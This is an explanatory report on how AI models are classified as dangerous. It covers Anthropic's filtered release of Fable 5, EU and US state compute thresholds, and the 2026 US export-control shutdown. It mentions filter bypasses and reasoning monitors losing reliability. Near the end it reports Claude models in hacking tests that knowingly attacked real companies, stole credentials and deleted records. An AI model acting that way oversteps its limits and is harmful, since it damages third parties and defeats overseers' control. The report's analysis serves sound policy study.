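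Published figures give little idea of how often filters block legitimate work. Anthropic estimated that the restriction on AI development would affect about 0.03 percent of Fable 5's traffic. That figure includes requests Anthropic meant to restrict, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and it doesn't cover biology or cybersecurity. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that an experimental version of its weapons filters increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Even an increase that small could seriously affect a small group of users. If biology made up 1 percent of traffic and all the extra refusals were in biology, the filters would block 38 percent of biology requests.

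A more useful figure would be the share of blocked requests that independent biologists and security researchers judged legitimate after reviewing a random sample from their fields. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. The company may have found them too strict or decided to accept more risk.

### Withholding Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5

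In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. On June 9 it released Fable 5 with filters, and said the model's abilities were similar to Mythos Preview's. A few trusted organisations received Mythos 5, a version without the strict biology and cyber filters. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 three days after its release, reportedly after warnings that Amazon researchers had got past its filters.

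Anthropic's frontier safety policy has no cyber threshold, so it doesn't settle whether either decision was right. According to *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the system card, the company judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but it responded to that danger with filters and access controls. It withheld the model because of a judgement about hacking, which the written thresholds don't cover. Anyone assessing the two decisions therefore has to look at their likely effects.

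| Decision | Evidence that it was right | Evidence that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold Mythos Preview | Public models could find few of the same flaws, and defenders repaired most of them during the delay | Public models could already find most of them, or defenders repaired few |
| Release Fable 5 with filters | Bypassing the filters is slow, or adds little to what other public models offer | A cheap bypass restores most of Mythos 5's hacking ability |

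Some evidence supports withholding Mythos Preview. Selected organisations given access to the model through Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to The Next Web, so its hacking ability was evidently real. Researchers could test whether that ability was unusual by giving the same software to models that were public in April and counting how many of the flaws those models find. They would also need to know how many of the flaws defenders had repaired by June.

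The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to gain access to Anthropic models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could access without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The argument over Fable 5 is about how good its filters needed to be. Anthropic said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), and that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The Center for AI Safety replied that Anthropic itself had considered the unfiltered version too dangerous to release. If people can easily bypass the filters, the public version could pose a serious risk too.

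Anthropic's comparison with earlier models isn't enough to answer this. Suppose new filters let through 1 percent of attacks instead of 10 percent, but each successful attack does 20 times as much harm because the model is more capable. Expected harm would double despite the better filters.

Finding one bypass doesn't show that releasing the model was a mistake. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system the institute tested had some weakness, but that the time its experts needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A rule against releasing any model with a known bypass would have kept every system it tested off the market.

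Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after releasing it, so the absence of a known disaster in that time is weak evidence of safety. Testers could learn more by giving the same 100 hacking tasks to Mythos 5, to Fable 5 with its filters bypassed, and to the best rival model that was public in June. Suppose Mythos 5 completes 80 tasks and the rival completes 45. If the bypassed Fable 5 completes 50, the bypass gives attackers little they didn't already have, and the release looks reasonable. If it completes 78, whether the release was reasonable depends on how much time and skill the bypass takes.

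## AI laws that set the category by rule

Legislators can define the category by a measurable quantity, usually the amount of computing used to train a model, which avoids much of the interpretation that AI companies' own thresholds require. Legislators set the threshold, and the developer calculates and reports its own total.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, give several reasons for counting the operations used in training. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, outsiders can verify it afterwards, and models trained with more computing are generally more capable. Large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. But the count doesn't track every danger, and better methods can reduce the computing that a capable model needs. They therefore recommend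 using a compute threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the first such compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the export-control entry for model weights has also been withdrawn. The compute thresholds still in use are mostly in European and state law.

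### How the EU labels a model

The EU's AI Act has a broad category for general-purpose models and a narrower one for those with "systemic risk". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, officials suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

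Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations.

1. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Here it knows before training begins.
2. With the notification, it may argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission considers the argument. If it rejects the argument, the model keeps the label.

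The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold that is as capable as those above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission keeps the label, the provider must wait another six months to ask again.

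If a model's count is above 10^25, the developer therefore has to show that the model is an exception. Below that, the Commission has to show that it belongs in the category. The Commission's call-in power is like the one behind the US export letters, except that the Act lists criteria for using it.

The provider of a model with this label must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider that violates these obligations up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

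These duties apply less clearly before a model's release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so OpenAI could argue that the duties did not yet apply to that model. The European Commission still expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Officials may therefore know about a model before they clearly have the power to require safeguards for it.

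### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. On August 24, its AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers to have already checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, and that it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions.

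According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, more than 30 providers received requests, mainly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office. The Commission can fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer, so a developer that understates how much computing it used risks a fine even if its model turns out to be harmless.

The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model on its own initiative or to have ruled publicly on a developer's rebuttal. It has focused more on accidents. On September 11, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, including every case in which a model had breached containment.

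The scientific panel, appointed in June, contributed some of those questions. In late November the panel was still discussing the scope of its initial work on cyber, biological and other risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, so its first alert may not come soon.

The EU AI Office has few people to check developers' claims. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began. Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In November, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be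 able to verify claims about computing and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

Even when the label is correct, the provider makes most of the difficult judgements about danger. Providers usually show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they must justify the level of risk they accept but can choose that level themselves. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment. Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such value judgements, so that it can compare and challenge those judgements.

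### An exemption that providers give themselves

For applications, the AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, but a provider may conclude that its product is not high-risk even if its use is listed. The product must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. A product with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

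Software that converts job applications into a standard layout probably performs a narrow procedural task. If it also ranks the applicants, it is high-risk. Software that highlights "relevant experience" for a recruiter is harder to classify. The company selling it might call this preparation, but an applicant whose experience was not highlighted could reasonably say that the software influenced the decision. The highlighting might also count as profiling.

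A provider that exempts its product must write down its reasons before selling it, show them to national authorities on request, and register the product in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, kept it. The amendments add several paragraphs to Article 6 but don't change the one that contains these duties. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* presents the changes to registration as a way to simplify compliance and reduce costs, so providers will probably have less to fill in.

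Keeping the register gives authorities a list of exempted products to audit, much as the 2026 biosafety policy allows random checks of researchers who say their work isn't dangerous. Authorities can also fine a provider that deliberately misclassified its product. But a company that never realises its product is on the high-risk list won't register it.

AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a machine, can be classed as high-risk if it is a "safety component". Legislators thought the old definition of that term risked covering too many systems. Under the new one, a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software intended only to make a robot arm work faster would normally be exempt, but it still counts as a safety component, whatever the provider intended, if its failure could injure somebody.

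The rules for listed uses apply from December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), so there is no record yet of how often providers wrongly exempt themselves. Before then, researchers could give the same 50 product descriptions to several companies' compliance teams and count the disagreements. Nobody seems to have done this for the amended rules.

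### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, counting both the original training run and later retraining. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", but the heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish some information about the model and report serious incidents, but wouldn't need a frontier safety policy.

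A large developer must publish such a policy and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer decides which abilities would create that risk, how to test for them and whether a model has them. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the alleged violation depends on the meaning of a document OpenAI wrote. Developers therefore have a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

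In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a report on implementing the law. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support leaving risk management to developers, who have much of the technical expertise, and having government bodies verify their claims. They expect this to produce evidence for better laws later. Legislators may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait.

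The report also shows that California still has much to decide, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues think the state needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Until it does, officials will have to accept many of the developers' claims without verifying them.

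New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and also targets developers with revenue above $500 million. The Illinois law explicitly covers development as well as deployment, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in the state laws apply when a company deploys a model. The laws affect training mostly indirectly, through annual outside audits and through assessments of the risks of internal use.

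### Four hard cases

In the EU, a model's training compute only creates a presumption about its capabilities. The threshold can therefore misclassify a model, either by missing one that matches the most advanced models or by including one that poses no systemic risk. In California, training compute defines the category, so a developer that counts it correctly has classified its model correctly, even if the law misses a danger. A missed danger is the same for the public under either law, but the European Commission can correct the classification of a single model, while California would have to change its law.

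The table applies both lines to four invented models.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that copies a larger one's hacking ability | 6 × 10^24 | No | No | Under-classification |
| Model that becomes dangerous when given hours to reason | 9 × 10^24 | No | No | Under-classification |
| Large chatbot that tests show to be harmless | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Over-classification |
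| Highly capable model whose developer stopped just short of the EU line | 9.9 × 10^24 | No | No | Under-classification |

The small model was made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If the larger model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the small one gained much of its ability with a fiftieth of the computing. The EU counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, but probably not the computing used to train the larger model.

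An outside developer may not know that figure. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes American fears that foreign developers are distilling US models, partly by buying other people's conversations with them. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered distilled models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The governor later negotiated a text closer to California's.

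Both laws count computing that changes a model through refinement after its main training run. Heron, the invented model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, is far above the EU's threshold and just below California's. Another 0.6 × 10^25 operations of refinement would put it above California's too. Neither law counts the computing Heron uses to answer questions, although longer reasoning helped raise its biology score.

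The category is also harder to define when one company fine-tunes another's model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for such fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it was 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

The EU provider of the harmless chatbot can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that it removed material on pathogens and hacking from the training data and that tests found little ability in either. California has no such procedure, but over-classification is probably less of a burden there because the law mostly requires a developer to publish documents and keep its own promises. A very large weather model would probably fall outside both laws because it isn't general-purpose.

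Over-classification is likely to become more common in the EU as developers train larger models. In April, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross the regulatory threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold dates from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to changing it, although the Act requires an update when necessary. Bertuzzi had earlier reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025).

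If 60 models passed the threshold and only ten of them matched the most advanced, five in six would be over-classified on that measure. Raising the threshold to 10^26 might remove many of those labels. But if the category depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, a model that can help a student build a weapon can drop out of it when better models appear, even though it is no safer than before.

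An update to the threshold would need to consider what models can do as well as how many exceed it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission prioritized reviewing the threshold and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

The fourth developer had planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations. It avoids the presumption by cutting about 6 percent, and probably loses very little capability. The Commission can still designate the model, but it has to notice it first, and patterns in the reported figures could help. If five developers reported totals between 9.5 and 9.99 × 10^24 and none reported a total slightly above 10^25, officials would have good reason to ask for the training logs.

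## The US government's designations of AI models in 2026

The European and state laws publish numerical thresholds that developers can compare their models with. In 2026 the US government restricted models without publishing any threshold. It did so through a letter to one company and a request to another, while its agencies were still preparing a secret test of models' hacking ability.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

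The June 2 order gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Read strictly, that sentence lets the director set the threshold but doesn't say who decides whether a particular model meets it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) takes the sentence to cover decisions about individual models too. The drafters probably meant this, since the order gives that job to nobody else.

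The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The trusted partners get access after the government's period ends, so the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days.

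The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government wants to spread these models as well as restrict them because a model that is good at finding security flaws can help people fix them or exploit them.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But this clause applies only to its own section, and the order's general provisions leave each agency's existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department could therefore require an export licence under a different law, as it did ten days later, without contradicting the order's wording. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes its label would need to bring a claim under another law.

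### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. Soon afterward, the government learned that the Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to foreigners working for Anthropic. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit for the government's records. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all of them.

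The order was meant to keep a hacking tool from America's adversaries, but it also cut off the public, organisations using Mythos 5 for defensive work and, according to Defense One, parts of the NSA. Two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and knew the letter would do this. That is plausible, but officials who hadn't thought about how Anthropic would identify foreigners could have sent the same letter.

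Access returned in stages. On June 26, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. The approved organisations comprised over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

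The government still influenced access after the controls were lifted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with officials on when to let more American and foreign partners use Mythos 5.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Much of the government's case comes from unnamed officials. The table lists their claims separately from those in Lutnick's letter and in the testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department bureau in charge of export controls.

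| Issue | The government's account | Who gave it | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models | Lutnick's letter | The letter gave no specific details of the concern |
| The trigger | Another company claimed to have got past the safeguards | An unnamed official | The bypass was narrow, and other public models could find the same minor flaws |
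| The evidence | The government made its own assessment of the risks | Kessler, in July | By June 12 the company had received only verbal evidence |
| Before the order | Anthropic would not pause the release | An unnamed official | An unnamed person close to the company said the government had approved it |
| The remedy | Lock the models down until the government has hardened its own systems | An unnamed official | A narrow bypass doesn't justify recalling a model from hundreds of millions of people |

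Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports the claim that the government tested Fable 5 and approved it, while Axios' *Scoop* reports the claim that Anthropic refused to pause. Both claims about the release could be true, because officials might have approved it and then changed their minds. Bove cites a *Politico* report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 off the market, which suggests that at least one request came after the launch.

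The stated reasons would also justify shutdowns of different lengths. A shutdown over the bypass could end once Anthropic had fixed it, but a better filter wouldn't help much if the problem was that government systems weren't ready for such a capable model. Lutnick said in his June 26 letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, and Commerce lifted the order on Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained a new filter, so the government seems to have treated the bypass as the main problem.

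Anthropic's later tests support its view that the bypass was minor. At least eight other models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. The tests don't rule out that someone could have extended the bypass to something worse, though Anthropic said no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

The new filter that resulted from the government's intervention blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

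Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that researchers at this centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that Fable 5 had when Commerce restricted it, though they might still have thought the remaining risk too high for such a capable model.

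Outsiders can't tell, because the government hasn't published the assessment behind the letter. They may see even less of the centre's work in future. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office mentions reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings.

### The order and the five tasks

The Commerce Department had no published category of dangerous AI models to apply. It used a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a later letter, Lutnick called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "the Covered Models", but the term seems to cover only the models named in the letter.

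There was no public threshold either. The classified benchmark wasn't due until August, so Anthropic couldn't have compared Fable 5 with a standard before releasing the model. Other developers couldn't tell from the letter whether their own models were dangerous enough to prompt one.

The government says it measured the risk, but it did so without the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that Commerce doesn't need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter, and that this letter had no interagency review. Skipping the review saved time, but Commerce also lost a chance to hear that parts of the NSA depended on Mythos 5.

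The letter fell short of a reasoned decision because it named a danger without giving the evidence for it. Anthropic contested the decision by negotiating. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, according to a person close to the company. The department that had issued the order also decided when to lift it, and no outside body ruled on whether it had been justified. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

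No one can say whether the government over-classified Fable 5 in the strict sense, because there was no rule to compare its decision with. Keysight could at least argue about what "directly related" meant, whereas critics of the June order can argue only that it did more harm than good.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. With such a scale, both sides could have argued about specific criteria in June. But some of the companies drafting it develop models that it would be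 used to judge, and somebody would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

### Did the earlier conflict play a part?

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. After the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge paused some of the measures against the company, writing that they "appear designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. A senior Pentagon official called the ruling a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

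The ruling makes retaliation in June more believable, but it concerned different measures and mostly a different department. Commerce also had a specific report to react to. Kessler wouldn't confirm a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

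OpenAI's case is the closest comparison. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, officials also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so they weren't worried only about a company they disliked. But they made a request to OpenAI, whereas they gave Anthropic an order and threatened criminal penalties. That difference could reflect a grudge. It could also be because OpenAI had shown officials its model for a month and agreed to wait, while Anthropic's model was already public and the company had reportedly refused to withdraw it. The government's internal records would be better evidence, as would its response to a similar bypass of a rival's model.

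Officials may also have wanted to get other companies to cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June executive order's process. His answer supports the view that the voluntary process is backed by a threat. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research.

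### Acting before the evidence is complete

A government sometimes has to act before it knows whether a danger is real. An attacker can use a bypass within hours, and the theft of a file or damage to a power grid may be impossible to undo. Even a well-designed statutory process could take weeks to reach a decision. Anthropic had itself kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, so officials had good reason to take a report about Fable 5 seriously.

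But the need for speed justifies a shutdown only until officials could get better evidence. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that attackers can now use a model's full hacking ability. If attackers can, each day the model stays online causes $500 million of harm. Each day of shutdown costs $20 million either way.

Shutting the model down at once prevents $50 million of expected harm a day and costs $20 million a day, so it is clearly worthwhile. Suppose that after three days, tests show that rival models can do the same things, and the chance falls to 1 percent. Each further day prevents only $5 million of expected harm but still costs $20 million. Society gains $90 million if officials lift the order after three days, but loses $135 million if they lift it after 18 days.

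The invented figures suggest judging the first weekend of the shutdown separately from the following two weeks, though they don't show that the real shutdown was too long. Anthropic claimed on the first evening that it had already compared the reported ability with that of other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Officials were right not to accept this on the company's word alone, but they could probably have repeated the comparison in days. If they did and found a reason to continue the shutdown, they haven't published it.

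### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On June 26 it instead released the model to about 20 companies, after a month of previews with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news". Officials gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on July 8, after a 12-day delay.

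Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said it was limiting the launch at the government's request and had "shared" the participants with the government. Axios reports that the government had approved them. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. That would effectively require a licence for each customer, whereas sharing a list leaves the choice with OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, but OpenAI also said that such reviews were not sustainable.

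The framework was still unfinished, so the government seems to have restricted GPT-5.6 without first giving it a designation. According to TechSpot, the restriction was meant to let intelligence agencies identify threats before malicious actors could use the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, took part in July's break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in doesn't prove that officials were wrong to approve the launch, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing and limiting the number of customers wouldn't have prevented it. A review that focuses on who can buy a model will miss some of the danger from how its developer uses it.

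### The framework that companies have seen

The White House met its August deadline but declined to publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with companies on August 4, and those who attended agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

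Outsiders know about its contents only from unnamed people at those meetings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition could be broader than the executive order's, which mentions only cyber ability. A model that could help design a pathogen might now qualify, depending on who interprets the terms.

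The definition excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If two developers built models with identical hacking ability and one planned to publish the weights, officials would review only the closed model. Its developer could still withdraw it after release, but the other developer couldn't recall downloaded copies, so the last useful review of the open model would be before release. The exemption therefore causes the rule to under-classify models whose release is hardest to reverse.

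During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep a covered model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who uses it. These precautions could reduce the risk of theft or of an accident during testing. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing at that stage shows more accurately what customers will get, but the developer may already have been using the model internally for months.

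The NSA has its own reasons for wanting the models. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August. According to Defense One, a national security directive in June required intelligence and defence agencies to give their staff access to the most advanced models without delay. The NSA was already using a version of Mythos experimentally, to test American military defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

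The agency that decides whether a model is dangerous also benefits from early access to dangerous models. This gives it a reason to set the threshold low, since a designation lets it ask for up to 30 days with a model before the developer's other partners get it. That interest also motivates it to learn what the models can do, and few civilian regulators could match its expertise. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model.

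Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It said it was seeking only the text, participants, terms and legal authority, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The government at first seemed likely to release something. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September.

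On October 30, the government withheld all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records. One record is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government cited three exemptions for it: one for classified information, one for information that another law keeps secret, and one mainly for internal deliberations and legal advice.

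The first and third of these are surprising. In August a White House official defended the decision not to publish by saying "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", which suggested that the framework was unclassified. The official may have meant only part of it, or somebody may have classified it later. It is also odd to treat a finished document as internal after going through it with companies.

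The identities of the covered models were still secret when Conner wrote in October. The government could have designated models since then without anyone outside the government and the developer knowing, and the order doesn't guarantee that the developer would be told. The government's next widely reported intervention was again a private request to particular companies. In early December, the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research.

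## What each error costs for AI risk

The Commerce Department ended its shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days by lifting the controls, but a developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model may be unable to reverse the decision. This makes under-classification seem like the much worse mistake. There is good evidence for some of the harm it can do, including real break-ins, but the worst outcomes are still projections.

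### When a dangerous model gets too low a label

A developer that underrates a model's danger will probably guard its weights too lightly, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the company concluded its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

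The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that unauthorised users have reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. That shows a gap in protection but not a theft, because using a model is different from having a copy of it. No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, so any estimate of the damage from one is a projection. Rivals may also copy a model's abilities without its weights, which better protection of the weights wouldn't prevent. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

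If Moonshot did copy Fable, its K3 model doesn't seem to have caught up in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine. On average, the strongest models turned 20 of the flaws into full control of the target, while K3 didn't manage this with any of them.

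The same tests show that K3 was released without effective safeguards against misuse. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts it completed the whole 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and K3 started with access to it. The result suggests that K3 could attack a small, badly protected company if someone told it to, but it doesn't show how often attackers use the model that way or how much damage they do.

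Publishing the weights makes such a mistake permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that users can often undo the model's training to refuse requests. When V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused some hacking tasks, the testers tried again a few times.

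AISI found that the best open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't predict whether open models will also match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to repair their systems, and a developer that rates an open model as less dangerous than it is leaves them less time.

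### Simulations that reached the real internet

The best-documented harm comes from using models internally before their risks are known. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model played an attacker in a fictional scenario and had to find a secret on another machine. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

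| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its fictional target's name, took credentials and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Argued itself back into believing in the simulation |
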